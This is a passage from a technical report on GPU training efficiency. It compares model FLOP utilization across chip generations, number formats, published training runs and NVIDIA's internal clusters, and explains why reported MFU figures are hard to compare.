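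| Model | GPU | Change of format | Ratio of peaks | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | H100 | BF16 to FP8 | 2 | 1.59 |
| GPT-3 175B, December 2024 | H100 | BF16 to FP8 | 2 | 1.46 |
| Llama 3 70B, 64 GPUs | H100 | BF16 to FP8 | 2 | 1.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (mixture-of-experts) | GB200 | BF16 to MXFP8 | 2 | 1.22 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | GB200 | FP8 to NVFP4 | 2 | 1.38 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | GB300 | FP8 to NVFP4 | 3 | 1.35 |
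| Nemotron 3 Super (mixture-of-experts) | GB300 | MXFP8 to NVFP4 | 3 | 1.04 |

None of the jobs came close to the ratio of the peaks. One reason is that the multiplications themselves speed up by less than the specifications suggest, as tests on single chips have found. The other is that a lower-precision format speeds up only part of each training step. If FP8 halves the time for a share f of the BF16 step and leaves the rest unchanged, then:

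Speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f/2)

A speed-up of 1.59 corresponds to an f of about 74%, and DeepSeek-V3's speed-up of 1.22 corresponds to about 37%. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which does little arithmetic per token but has to send each token to experts on other GPUs and collect the results, so the number format affects less of the total time. NVIDIA measured a smaller gain of 13% for DeepSeek-V3 on the GB300 in late 2025, from 961 TFLOP/s in BF16 to 1,088 in MXFP8.

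Attention was long one of the steps that stayed in 16 bits. In its MLPerf entries, NVIDIA kept the inputs to the attention multiplications in BF16 until late 2025. Moving them to FP8 made the attention kernel up to 1.3 times as fast, but sped up training of Llama 3.1 8B by only 5%.

Better software can also reduce the advantage of a low-precision format. In the GPT-3 runs, FP8 was 1.74 times as fast as BF16 in January 2024 but only 1.46 times as fast in December, because the BF16 software had improved more. The December runs used 3.63 joules per token in BF16 and 2.46 in FP8, a ratio of 1.48. This is nearly the same as the speed-up, so the cluster drew about the same power in both formats.

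Tokens per second don't measure how well the model learns, which becomes a practical concern with 4-bit numbers. For its first MLPerf entries in NVFP4, NVIDIA switched back to FP8 for the last few training iterations to improve accuracy. A complete run may therefore speed up slightly less than the steady speed in NVFP4 suggests.

### From the H100 to Blackwell

The FP8 peak is 1,979 TFLOP/s for the H100 and about 5,000 for the GB200, or 2.5 times as high. The GB300 has a higher 4-bit peak, but its 8-bit peak is assumed here to be the same as the GB200's. The next table shows throughput per GPU in 8-bit formats, with MFU in parentheses. The DeepSeek-V3 row is from *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, and the other rows are from different editions of NVIDIA's *Performance Summary*. NVIDIA sells these chips and tuned the jobs itself, so the figures are closer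 to the best achievable performance than to what a typical customer gets.

| Model and number of GPUs | H100, TFLOP/s | GB200, TFLOP/s | GB300, TFLOP/s | GB200 over H100 (2.5 on paper) | GB300 over H100 (2.5 on paper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, 8 GPUs, late 2025 | 744 (38%) | 1,622 (32%) | 1,933 (39%) | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3 70B, 64 GPUs, early 2026 | 736 (37%) | 1,956 (39%) | 2,353 (47%) | 2.7 | 3.2 |
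| Llama 3.1 405B, 1,024 H100s or 256 Blackwell GPUs, June 2026 | 822 (42%) | 2,129 (43%) | 2,646 (53%) | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 1,024 H100s or 256 Blackwell GPUs, March 2026 | 368 (19%) | 1,048 (21%) | 1,233 (25%) | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3 30B (mixture-of-experts), 16 H100s or 8 Blackwell GPUs, June 2026 | 203 (10%) | 936 (19%) | 1,041 (21%) | 4.6 | 5.1 |

Utilization fell by a third from the A100 to the H100 in the Meta and Carnegie Mellon test, but it fell little or not at all from the H100 to Blackwell in most of these jobs. The smaller change fits Blackwell's specifications, since memory and NVLink bandwidth increased roughly in proportion to peak throughput. The exception is the smallest dense model, whose MFU fell by about 5 percentage points on the GB200. In the 405-billion-parameter test, the H100s were at a disadvantage because the same batch was split among four times as many chips,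 but the gains were almost the same in the 70-billion-parameter test, which used equal numbers of GPUs.

The throughput of mixture-of-experts models rose by more than the ratio of the peaks, partly because of the GB200's large NVLink network. The GB200's peak is only 11% higher than the B200's, but its NVLink network connects 72 GPUs instead of 8. In early 2026, NVIDIA measured 1,046 TFLOP/s per GB200 and 725 per B200 for DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GPUs, a difference of 44%. The GB200 had no advantage for Qwen3 30B (607 TFLOP/s, compared with 614 for the B200), which ran on only 8 GPUs and so fit inside one B200 server.

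On Qwen3 30B, throughput per GB200 rose from 607 to 936 TFLOP/s between early 2026 and June, while throughput per H100 went from 208 to 203. The GB200's lead grew from 2.9-fold to 4.6-fold with no change in hardware. The H100 might also run this model faster if engineers put as much work into tuning it for that chip, so the 4.6-fold lead probably overstates the hardware's contribution.

NVIDIA's mixture-of-experts tests also force tokens to be spread evenly among the experts. In a real run, some experts receive more tokens than others, and the GPUs holding the less busy experts have to wait. This would lower absolute throughput on every chip, though the ratios between chips might change less.

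MLPerf results give lower ratios. In the November 2025 round, NVIDIA used NVFP4 to train Llama 3.1 405B on 2,560 Blackwell GPUs in 18.79 minutes, three times as fast as its earlier entry with the same number of Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100. A GB200 has about five times the peak in NVFP4 that an H100 has in FP8, so the speedup was about three fifths of the ratio between the peaks. Performance per Blackwell GPU had risen 42% since the previous round, when NVIDIA did not yet use 4-bit training, so the first Blackwell results were only about 2.1 times as fast as Hopper.

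### Separating hardware from software within Blackwell

Comparing the GB300 with the GB200 tests what hardware contributes besides peak throughput. In June 2026, the GB300 trained Llama 3.1 405B 24% faster than the GB200 in FP8, although its assumed peak is no higher. In NVFP4, where its peak is 50% higher, it was only 21% faster, so the extra 4-bit throughput seems to have contributed little.

NVIDIA attributes the GB300's lead to more memory and a larger power budget. More memory lets engineers avoid recomputation and split the model among fewer GPUs, so the chips spend less time on communication. The settings in NVIDIA's tables are consistent with this, as the FP8 run used 8 pipeline stages on the GB300 and 16 on the GB200. The lead varies widely between models. In August 2026, NVIDIA's *Performance Summary* listed the GB300 as 28% faster on DeepSeek-V3, 39% faster on the mixture-of-experts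 model Nemotron 3 Ultra and 6% faster on DeepSeek-V4 Flash, all in MXFP8.

NVIDIA's marketing sometimes combines hardware and software gains in one figure. In a post about a training record, NVIDIA reports 1,648 TFLOP/s per GB300 on DeepSeek-V3, up from an earlier GB200 result of 606, and describes the gain as about 3x "in a single generation". With the June 2026 software, however, the GB200 reached 1,292 TFLOP/s on the same model, so software and settings account for a factor of 2.1 and the newer hardware for 1.3.

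The GB300's result rose 27% in the three months before June 2026, from 1,298 to 1,648 TFLOP/s. According to NVIDIA, much of the work went into removing delays caused by the host computer. Mixture-of-experts models calculate during each step how many tokens go to each expert, and the GPU previously had to communicate repeatedly with the host's processor. The new software keeps these counts on the GPU and launches the whole training step as one prerecorded sequence.

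NVIDIA attributes a gain of more than 8% to this change combined with fusing small steps into matrix multiplications. Better overlap of communication added 8%, faster routing of tokens to experts 5%, and more even pipeline stages 4%. These gains multiply to about 27%, which would account for the whole increase. However, NVIDIA also moved attention to 8 bits and does not give a separate figure for its effect.

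Throughput depends on the choice of training software as well as its version. Over six months, NVIDIA made Google's JAX library nearly 10 times as fast on DeepSeek-V3, reaching 1,025 TFLOP/s per GB300. It must have started near 100 TFLOP/s, or about 2% of the assumed FP8 peak. NVIDIA's own Megatron Core software was still 61% faster than the improved JAX on the same model and chip.

### First results for Rubin

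NVIDIA's next generation, Vera Rubin, debuted in MLPerf on November 16, 2026. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports up to twice the performance per GPU of the GB300. The factor of two applies to one of the seven benchmarks, DeepSeek-V3, which 1,024 Rubin GPUs trained in 4.14 minutes and 1,024 GB300s in 8.03. The other six benchmarks cover dense language models, image generation, recommendation and reinforcement learning on 64 to 128 GPUs, and NVIDIA (2026) lists speed-ups of 1.4 to 1.6 for them. The median speed-up across all seven is 1.5.

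These speed-ups alone don't show whether utilization rose or fell. Utilization fell on any benchmark where the ratio of Rubin's peak throughput to the GB300's is larger than the measured speed-up. That ratio depends on the mix of number formats, and MLPerf entries can use more than one, as NVIDIA's did in 2025. The speed-up on DeepSeek-V3 does match the increase in NVLink bandwidth, since each Rubin GPU has 3.6 TB/s, twice as much as a GB300. This model depends heavily on communication between GPUs, but the comparison is too limited to show that bandwidth was the cause.

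These first results are probably too low because Rubin was new, while the GB300 entries had benefited from more than a year of software tuning. NVIDIA has since rerun three of the benchmarks on Rubin with newer software and obtained shorter training times.

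## Utilization reported by finished training runs

Benchmarks measure a few minutes of training at settings that engineers choose for speed. In a full run, developers also need a good model, so they choose the batch size, sequence length and number format partly for model quality. Some developers report the run's MFU in their technical papers, and others publish enough data for outsiders to calculate it. These figures are the most direct public evidence of the utilization that large runs achieve. However, developers count the arithmetic in different ways, and many publish nothing.

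### The comparison in the PaLM paper

The PaLM paper, which introduced MFU in 2022, also used published data to calculate it for three older models. OpenAI's GPT-3 had an MFU of 21.3% on V100s, DeepMind's Gopher had 32.5% on Google's TPU v3 chips, and Microsoft and NVIDIA's Megatron-Turing NLG had 30.2% on A100s. PaLM reached 46.2% on 6,144 TPU v4 chips.

PaLM's HFU was 57.8%, so its chips performed about 25% more operations than the model required. Full recomputation would have added about 33%. Slow communication lowers MFU and HFU by the same proportion, because both are calculated from the same time and the same peak. *MLSYS·IM* therefore mistakenly attributes the gap between PaLM's MFU and HFU partly to the exchange of gradients between the two halves of the cluster.

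PaLM's lead over the other models was partly due to its architecture, not just better chips or software. PaLM computes its attention and feed-forward layers in parallel, whereas the other three compute them one after the other. Google acknowledges that this design is easier to run efficiently and that PaLM's MFU is therefore not directly comparable with the rest. Megatron-Turing NLG's 30.2% was also far below what its hardware could achieve, since Korthikanti and colleagues later reached 54.2% with a model of the same size on the same number of A100s.

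Many papers from before 2022 counted recomputation as useful work. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, reported 52% of peak for a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 A100s. Multiplying by Google's conversion factor of 0.75 gives an MFU of 39%. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) recalculates another Megatron-LM result in more detail, for a 76-billion-parameter model that ran at 140 of 312 TFLOP/s, or 45%. The model's MFU comes out at 34.8%, compared with 33.7% using the 0.75 factor. Comparing the original 52% with the 41% that Meta reported for Llama 3 in 2024 would wrongly suggest that utilization had fallen.

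### Large runs from 2020 to 2026

The table below extends the comparison to later models. The 2024 rows come from *MegaScale* and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The 2025 rows come from *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), Meta's announcement of Llama 4, and *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025). *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* describes the hardware of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and *Pangu Ultra MoE* describes a model trained on Huawei's Ascend chips. The 2026 rows come from the *Beam Model Technical Report* and *Neurograf v1* (Rotaru, 2026), a report on a family of Romanian language models.

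The year is when the MFU figure, or the speed used to calculate it, appeared. The last column is MFU times the assumed peak, except where the developer published the throughput directly. The peaks for the TPU v3 and v4 are Google's specifications.

| Year | Model | Chips | Format | Assumed peak, TFLOP/s | MFU | TFLOP/s per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3, 175B | V100 | FP16 | 125 | 21.3% | 27 |
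| 2022 | Gopher, 280B | 4,096 TPU v3 | BF16 | 123 | 32.5% | 40 |
| 2022 | Megatron-Turing NLG, 530B | 2,240 A100 | 16-bit | 312 | 30.2% | 94 |
| 2022 | PaLM, 540B | 6,144 TPU v4 | BF16 | 275 | 46.2% | 127 |
| 2024 | *MegaScale* test model, 175B | 12,288 A100-generation | 16-bit | 312 | 55.2% | 172 |
| 2024 | Llama 3, 405B | 8,192 H100 | BF16 | 989 | 43% | 430 |
| 2024 | Llama 3, 405B, long sequences | 16,384 H100 | BF16 | 989 | 38% | 380 |
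| 2025 | Llama 4 Behemoth (mixture-of-experts) | about 32,000 GPUs, assumed H100 | FP8 | 1,979 | 19.7% | 390 |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-V3, 671B (mixture-of-experts) | 2,048 H800 | mostly FP8 | 989 (BF16) | 38.9% | 385 |
| 2025 | Pangu Ultra MoE | about 6,000 Ascend | – | – | 30.0% | – |
| 2026 | Neurograf, 3.2B | 4 H100 | BF16 | 990 | 51.9% | 514 |
| 2026 | Neurograf, 6B | 4 H100 | BF16 | 990 | 41.8% | 414 |
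| 2026 | Beam, 501B (mixture-of-experts), pretraining | 6,144 GB300 | BF16 | 2,250 | 21% | 473 |
| 2026 | Beam, 32,000-token context | GB300 | BF16 | 2,250 | 13.7% | 308 |
| 2026 | Beam, 512,000-token context | GB300 | BF16 | 2,250 | 7.7% | 173 |

GPT-3's training and Beam's pretraining had almost the same MFU, but the GB300's assumed peak is 18 times the V100's, so achieved throughput per chip rose about 18-fold. Runs between the two often had twice their utilization, so comparing only these two gives a misleading picture of how MFU changed.

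ByteDance's 55.2% is the highest MFU in the table, but it comes from a controlled scaling test of the company's production system, so it belongs more with the benchmark results than with the finished runs. Among runs that produced a model and used more than a thousand chips, PaLM has the highest MFU.

Llama 3's utilization changed with the phase of training. Meta reports MFU for three configurations, each with a batch of 16 million tokens. On 8,192 GPUs, 64 copies of the model each processed 32 sequences per batch, and MFU was 43%. On 16,384 GPUs, 128 copies each processed 16 sequences, which left fewer microbatches to keep the pipeline full, and MFU fell to 41%. In the last phase, Meta lengthened the sequences from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens and divided each one among 16 GPUs, and MFU was 38%.

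Beam's MFU varied much more. Reflection, its developer, reached 21% in steady pretraining, but restarts lowered the average to 18%. A kernel that normalizes each layer's output had occupied so many of the GPU's processors that communication had to wait. Replacing it shortened each training step by 10%. Two common causes of low MFU don't apply, because Reflection kept each layer's attention and expert computation within a single NVL72 rack and pretraining needed no recomputation.

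NVIDIA's test of DeepSeek-V3 on GB300s reached 961 TFLOP/s per chip in BF16, about twice the rate of Beam's pretraining. Part of the difference is that DeepSeek-V3 does more arithmetic per token, with 37 billion active parameters against Beam's 23.4 billion. NVIDIA's test also spread tokens evenly among the experts and used far fewer GPUs. Reflection kept the running output that passes from layer to layer in 32 bits for numerical stability, which increases the amount of data to move.

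MFU varied widely with model size on the smallest cluster in the table, where Rotaru trained five models on the same four H100s and the same 131 billion tokens. It was 12.4% for the model with 160 million parameters, between 48% and 52% for those with 560 million to 3.2 billion, and 41.8% for the one with 6 billion. The smallest model processed the most tokens per second, but each step contained so little arithmetic that fixed overhead, such as starting kernels, took most of the time. Rotaru suspects that memory and communication slowed the largest model but did not profile the kernels to check. The five runs together used 9.06×10²¹ FLOP in 5,682 GPU-hours, which gives an average MFU of about 45%.

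### Why the percentages are not comparable

Developers agree on the definition of MFU but not on how to count the model's operations or which peak throughput to divide by. Some of their choices change the result by a few percent, others by a factor of two or more.

Reflection counts 6 FLOP per active parameter, which leaves out the arithmetic that attention uses to compare tokens. In Beam's pretraining this omits only about 2% of the total, because tokens attend only to others in the same document and most documents are short. Attention's share is much larger in other models. *ForgeTrain* (2026), which describes training software written by AI, puts it at 18.8% for a model with half a billion parameters and 26.5% for one with 130 million, both with sequences of 4,096 tokens. Small models have narrow layers, so their weight matrices need less arithmetic relative to attention.

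Long sequences have an even larger effect. Llama 3 has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. By the formula for causal attention (6SdL), attention takes about 4% of the arithmetic at 8,192 tokens and 40% at 131,072. If Meta counted attention this way, applying Reflection's rule to the long-sequence phase would lower that phase's MFU from 38% to 23%, with no change in speed. Beam's 7.7% at a context of 512,000 tokens already leaves attention out, so the chips may have been much busier than that. How much busier depends on the lengths of the documents.

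**Causal masking.** Developers also differ on whether to count the half of the attention matrix that needs no computation. DeepSeek reports an MFU of 43.7% counting the whole matrix, as Megatron does, and 38.9% counting only the half that the model needs. The difference of 4.8 percentage points is 12% of the lower figure. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), a paper on training with Huawei's chips, counts only the needed half. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* follows the PaLM paper in counting the whole matrix.

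A language model first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token in a table. The table can hold many parameters, but looking up a row takes no multiplication, so many developers leave those parameters out when they count FLOP. This hardly changes the count for a large model, but it matters more for a small one. For the smallest Neurograf model, the reported speed and MFU imply about 740 million FLOP per token. Counting all 160 million parameters, at 6 FLOP each, would give 960 million and raise the MFU from 12.4% to about 16%.

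**Active and total parameters.** Counting all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model, instead of only the active ones, would multiply the calculated MFU by 18 for DeepSeek-V3 and 21 for Beam. An error this large is usually easy to spot because it pushes MFU above 100%. The error is harder to notice in a model that uses a third or half of its parameters. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, uses the total when the number of active parameters is unknown, so some of its figures could be several times too high.

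An FP8 training run's MFU is twice as high when calculated from the chip's BF16 peak instead of its FP8 peak. Meta reported 390 TFLOP/s per GPU for Llama 4 Behemoth, which is 19.7% of an H100's FP8 peak and 39.4% of its BF16 peak. Comparing the 19.7% with Llama 3's 41%, which uses the BF16 peak, would suggest that utilization had halved, although throughput per GPU fell by only a few percent. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* labels its ratio "BF16 MFU" to avoid such confusion.

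Smaller disagreements about the peak are common too. Reflection uses 2,250 TFLOP/s, which it gives as the BF16 peak of a lower-power version of the B300. With the 2,500 TFLOP/s that others assume for the GB300, Beam's pretraining would have an MFU of 18.9%. Some papers don't state a peak. *HyperParallel-FSDP* calculates the peak behind its own results, about 353 TFLOP/s per chip, by dividing throughput by MFU, both taken from its training logs.

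MFU normally uses the full duration of a training step, including the time chips spend waiting. For TPUs, *CCL-Bench 1.0* divides the number of operations by only the time the chip spent running the counted operations. Its TPU figures therefore leave out some of the waiting that MFU is supposed to include, and are likely to be higher than MFU calculated from the same run's tokens per second.

### One run on six different bases

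DeepSeek-V3's throughput per GPU can be calculated from its published training speed. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 180,000 H800 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, or 1,543 tokens per second for each GPU. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so training takes 222 billion FLOP per token by the 6-FLOP rule, and each GPU did about 343 TFLOP/s. The H800 is a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China, with the same peak throughput but slower NVLink.

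| What the numerator counts | Peak in the denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters and the whole attention matrix | 989 TFLOP/s (BF16) | 43.7% |
| Active parameters and causal attention | 989 TFLOP/s (BF16) | 38.9% |
| Active parameters only | 989 TFLOP/s (BF16) | 34.6% |
| Active parameters and causal attention | 1,979 TFLOP/s (FP8) | 19.5% |
| Active parameters only | 1,979 TFLOP/s (FP8) | 17.3% |
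| All 671 billion parameters | 989 TFLOP/s (BF16) | about 630% |

DeepSeek published the first two percentages, and the others follow from its training speed. All are defensible except the one in the last row, which is a mistake. The FP8 percentages somewhat understate how well the run used the chip, because DeepSeek did part of the work in 16 bits. The best denominator for measuring this would lie between the FP8 and 16-bit peaks.

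The third row uses the same rule as Beam's 21%, so it allows a fairer comparison of two large mixture-of-experts runs on different GPU generations. Beam's GB300s had 2.3 times the assumed BF16 peak of DeepSeek's H800s but did only 1.4 times as much arithmetic per second. DeepSeek also gained speed from FP8, while Reflection trained in BF16. The comparison therefore reflects choices of format and software as much as the chips.

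### From dense models to mixtures of experts

Every run in the table before 2025 trained a dense model, but most of the largest runs since then have trained mixtures of experts. These models need more communication per unit of arithmetic, which lowers MFU even on carefully tuned systems.

ByteDance's dense test model reached 55.2% MFU. *MegaScale-MoE* (2025) reports 32.5% for a mixture-of-experts model with 352 billion parameters, falling to 27.9% as the company added GPUs at a fixed batch size. The paper attributes this 14% relative drop to having fewer microbatches in each pipeline. The mixture-of-experts results also come from newer GPUs, so model type explains only part of the gap between them and the dense result. In a separate test on four kinds of GPU, MFU fell as the chips got faster. ByteDance's software still trained the 352-billion-parameter model 1.74 to 1.79 times as fast as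 Megatron-LM, so careful tuning continued to improve training speed.

Huawei's results are in the same range. Pangu Ultra MoE reached 30.0% MFU on about 6,000 Ascend chips, which the company attributes mainly to better handling of memory and of the traffic between experts. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports that the same techniques gave a 35% relative increase in MFU on a smaller model.

A mixture-of-experts model can process more tokens per chip than a dense model despite a lower MFU. Beam takes about 140 billion FLOP per token, so at 473 TFLOP/s each GB300 processed about 3,400 tokens per second. Llama 3 takes about 2.5 trillion FLOP per token, and each H100 processed about 160 tokens per second. Each of Beam's GPUs processed about 21 times as many tokens per second at half the utilization, and the GB300's higher peak throughput accounts for a factor of only 2.3. Which model made better use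 of its chips depends on how much each learns from a token, which MFU does not measure.

The change in model type makes utilization much harder to compare over time. The drop from Llama 3's 41% to Beam's 21% combines the effects of a new chip, a different kind of model, a less experienced developer and a different way of counting attention. The published data aren't enough to separate these effects reliably.

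### Epoch AI's estimate of the trend

The research organization Epoch AI examined utilization in a study of why the computation used to train the largest models has grown about 4.2-fold per year. It fitted an exponential trend to each possible cause and found that the number of chips per run grew 1.69-fold per year, training time 1.53-fold and the peak throughput of each chip 1.41-fold.

Utilization grew 1.1-fold per year (90% interval: 1.0 to 1.2), so an MFU of 30% would become 33% after one year. Epoch AI had utilization estimates for only 22 models. It calculated that utilization would account for 7% of the growth in training compute, with an interval from 0% to 12%. It left utilization out of the main analysis because both the sample and the effect were small.

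The interval gives a wide range of projections. Starting from 30%, utilization after four years would be 44% at the central estimate, 62% at the upper end, and still 30% at the lower end. Growth also can't continue at a constant rate, because H100s reached at most about 80% of their peak in tests of single matrix multiplications, and a training run involves much other work.

The finished runs in the table don't show steady growth either. MFU more than doubled in the two years between GPT-3 and PaLM, but no later run in the table on more than a thousand chips has exceeded PaLM's 46%, and the recent mixture-of-experts runs are well below it. If utilization had continued to grow by 10% per year from PaLM's level, it would have reached 68% by 2026. More plausibly, engineers had removed the most obvious inefficiencies by about 2022, and faster chips and sparser models have since offset most of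 the gains from better software.

### Who publishes utilization figures

The developers in the table had reasons to publish. Google introduced MFU in the same paper as a model that achieved higher MFU than its competitors, then used the comparison to promote its TPUs to cloud customers. Huawei argues that its chips can train a model comparable to DeepSeek's. ByteDance reported its MFU when it presented the training system that achieved it. Developers with mediocre results and nothing to sell have less reason to report them, so published figures probably overstate typical utilization.

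Some developers publish low figures. Rotaru reports 12.4% utilization for the smallest Neurograf model, and Reflection reports 7.7% for a phase of training that many papers would have left out. Both reports come from developers who describe their methods in detail as a matter of principle or strategy. This openness makes the published record less one-sided, but it also means that low figures come mainly from newcomers and small teams.

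The leading American labs have published very little about utilization. The table has no figures for Anthropic's models, Google's Gemini models, or OpenAI's models after GPT-3, and Google calculated the GPT-3 figure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style overview, recommends aiming for more than 40% but gives only an estimate for GPT-4. Labs have a reason to keep MFU secret, because competitors could combine it with the number of chips and the length of a run to calculate how much computation went into a model. Anjney Midha, who runs the computing company AMP, gives a more general reason in *The Professor of Outputmaxxing*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast. He says DeepMind holds research papers back for six months so that business staff can object to publication.

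Without data from these labs, outsiders have to rely on remarks like Midha's that the best MFU today is between 60% and 70%. Midha did not name a chip, format or model. ByteDance and Apple have both exceeded 60% on 256 chips, so the range is realistic for small jobs with dense models, but no published run on thousands of chips supports it. The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* cites a researcher at one of xAI's rivals who said most of the company's competitors find it difficult to get past 40%, which is closer to the published record.

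Selective publication could also distort a trend. GPT-3's 21.3% became known because OpenAI had released enough information for Google to calculate it. A lab with the same utilization today could withhold that information. If labs increasingly withhold low figures, average published utilization rises even when actual utilization does not, which could explain part of Epoch AI's small upward trend.

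### The reports about xAI

The lowest widely repeated figure for a major lab is for xAI, the Grok developer that SpaceX acquired in February 2026. In spring 2026, Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* described an internal memo by Michael Nicolls, the SpaceX executive who had become xAI's president. Nicolls called the training performance of xAI's computers "embarrassingly low" and planned to improve it significantly within two months. The article gives no percentage.

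The Information reported that xAI's MFU had been around 11% in recent weeks, citing a person who had seen the data in an internal memo. It credits Business Insider with an earlier report on the memo. A rival researcher told The Information that 11% was appallingly low.

Other outlets then changed the meaning of the number. Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* reported a ratio of arithmetic speeds as the share of chips in use. A company can have an MFU of 11% with every GPU running around the clock. The same article compares xAI with utilization rates of 43% for Meta and 46% for Google. It presents these as figures for their whole fleets, but they match the best phase of Llama 3's training and the 2022 run that produced PaLM, respectively.

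In a second version, xAI's utilization is below 10%. This figure seems to come from the written introduction to the Latent Space episode, which says, without giving a source, that xAI could be running at "sub-10% MFU". *都在说缺算力，90%的AI芯片却被“浪费”了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, attributed the remark to Midha, the episode's guest, and its opening summary extended the claim from xAI to leading AI labs in general.

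Neither number has a known first-hand source. The 11% figure comes from one anonymous person's account of an unpublished memo, and the figure below 10% has no traceable origin. It is more certain that xAI had a problem, because Business Insider saw the memo in which Nicolls complained about it.

Even if 11% is accurate, it is hard to interpret without knowing the number format and the peak. If it came from dividing BF16 throughput by an FP8 peak, the MFU against the usual BF16 peak would be 22%, about the same as Beam's. It also matters whether the figure describes one large run or an average over all the company's training chips, including idle ones. The Information attributes low utilization partly to pauses in which researchers analyze results and decide what to do next. Such pauses would lower an average over many chips but not the MFU of a run in progress.

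SpaceX has since found other customers for its GPUs. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that rentals to Anthropic and Google now bring in more than half of SpaceX's revenue, and that Elon Musk has warned engineers they could be fired for wasting GPUs.

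## What operators measure across fleets and whole runs

Developers mostly publish the training runs they tuned hardest. A company with thousands of GPUs also uses them for experiments, small jobs and attempts that fail. NVIDIA measured average utilization between 17% and 25% across its own jobs, well below the 41% that Meta reported for Llama 3. Steady-state MFU also leaves out the time a run loses to failures and restarts.

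### Measuring utilization with hardware counters

MFU is hard to collect across a fleet because someone has to work out the FLOP per token for every model. Pedersen and colleagues ran into this problem when they reviewed a group of NVIDIA's large internal clusters. Only about a fifth of the workloads reported an MFU. To cover the rest, the team used the same counter readings as in its tests of single matrix multiplications:

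Hardware-counter utilization = share of cycles in which the Tensor Cores are active × (actual clock ÷ maximum clock)

If an H100's Tensor Cores are active in 35% of cycles and its clock averages 1,500 MHz instead of 1,830, its utilization is 28.7%. A December 2026 post from NVIDIA renames this measure from OFU to Tensor FLOP Utilization (TFU).

The method doesn't require a formula for the model or a choice between the BF16, FP8 and NVFP4 peaks. A Tensor Core that works in every cycle at the maximum clock is running at the peak of whatever format it processes. Collecting the readings also adds little overhead. The chip averages Tensor Core activity over each interval but reports the clock only as a snapshot, which adds some noise. In a 50-minute test on a GB200, though, reading the counters every 30 seconds instead of every second changed the result by less than 0.22 percentage points.

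Because the counters include recomputation and padding, the result is closer to HFU than to MFU.

### Averages from NVIDIA's own jobs

Pedersen and colleagues compared the counters with reported MFU for 608 training jobs on H100s. A research group at NVIDIA ran the jobs in a commercial cluster over two weeks in August and September 2025. They came from 26 users, had 80 configurations and used between 8 and 5,888 GPUs. MFU averaged 25.1%, or about 248 TFLOP/s per GPU against a BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s.

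| GPUs per job | Number of jobs | Average MFU | Average difference between MFU and counters, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 28.7% | 7.5 |
| 16 | 48 | 23.8% | 12.2 |
| 64 | 52 | 23.6% | 2.2 |
| 128 | 48 | 24.3% | 4.5 |
| 256 | 76 | 20.1% | 9.1 |
| 288 | 65 | 40.1% | 18.0 |
| 512 | 144 | 23.9% | 3.6 |
| 736 | 11 | 24.2% | 3.6 |
| 768 | 57 | 16.9% | 1.2 |
| 1,024 | 49 | 35.0% | 4.1 |
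| 1,536 | 10 | 12.4% | 0.3 |
| 2,944 | 33 | 24.0% | 2.6 |
| 5,888 | 9 | 13.6% | 1.5 |

Utilization had no steady relation to the number of GPUs. Jobs on 2,944 GPUs averaged about the same MFU as jobs on 16, and those on 1,024 had more than twice the MFU of those on 768. In the controlled experiments, utilization fell as clusters grew, but those experiments compared the same model on clusters of different sizes. Here each group contains different models with different settings, and these differences outweighed the effect of cluster size. Some groups may also represent very few projects. The nine jobs on 5,888 GPUs had almost identical MFUs, so they were probably restarts of a single run.

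The counters gave an average of 25.0%, almost the same as the average MFU, because errors in opposite directions canceled out. For a typical job, the two measures differed by 6.2 points. Faulty formulas had inflated the MFU of some jobs, especially in the 288-GPU group. The average for the other 543 jobs was 23.3%.

The review of NVIDIA's internal clusters found an even lower average MFU, about 20% over two weeks. The review team considers 35% to 50% healthy. Only one-fifth of workloads reported an MFU, and if the teams running them paid more attention to efficiency than others did, the average across all workloads was lower still.

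A larger sample gives a similar result, although its source is weaker. An AI-generated summary in NVIDIA's December post gives an average of 17.2% for general language-model training and 30% to 40% for the best-tuned runs. The data cover 54.8 million GPU-hours, equivalent to about 6,250 GPUs for a year. The summary does not break the average down by chip or number format, and NVIDIA warns readers to verify important information in it. The average is plausible because it is close to the review's 20%. Because it is a counter reading, it includes any recomputation, so the corresponding MFU would be somewhat lower.

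In *GPU utilization is a confusing metric*, a note from the data-center advisory organization Uptime Institute, Smolaks (2025) estimates that training servers are operational only 80% of the time. While they run, even well-optimized models reach just 35% to 45% of the available compute performance. Multiplying the two gives 28% to 36%, which is higher than NVIDIA's averages, as expected for well-optimized models.

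### When software reports the wrong MFU

A mixture-of-experts job on 288 H100s had a reported MFU of 54%, but hardware counters measured 26%. The discrepancy exposed a miscount in the MFU formula, and when Pedersen and colleagues corrected it, the reported figure fell to 18%. Recomputation and padding could explain the remaining gap of 7 points.

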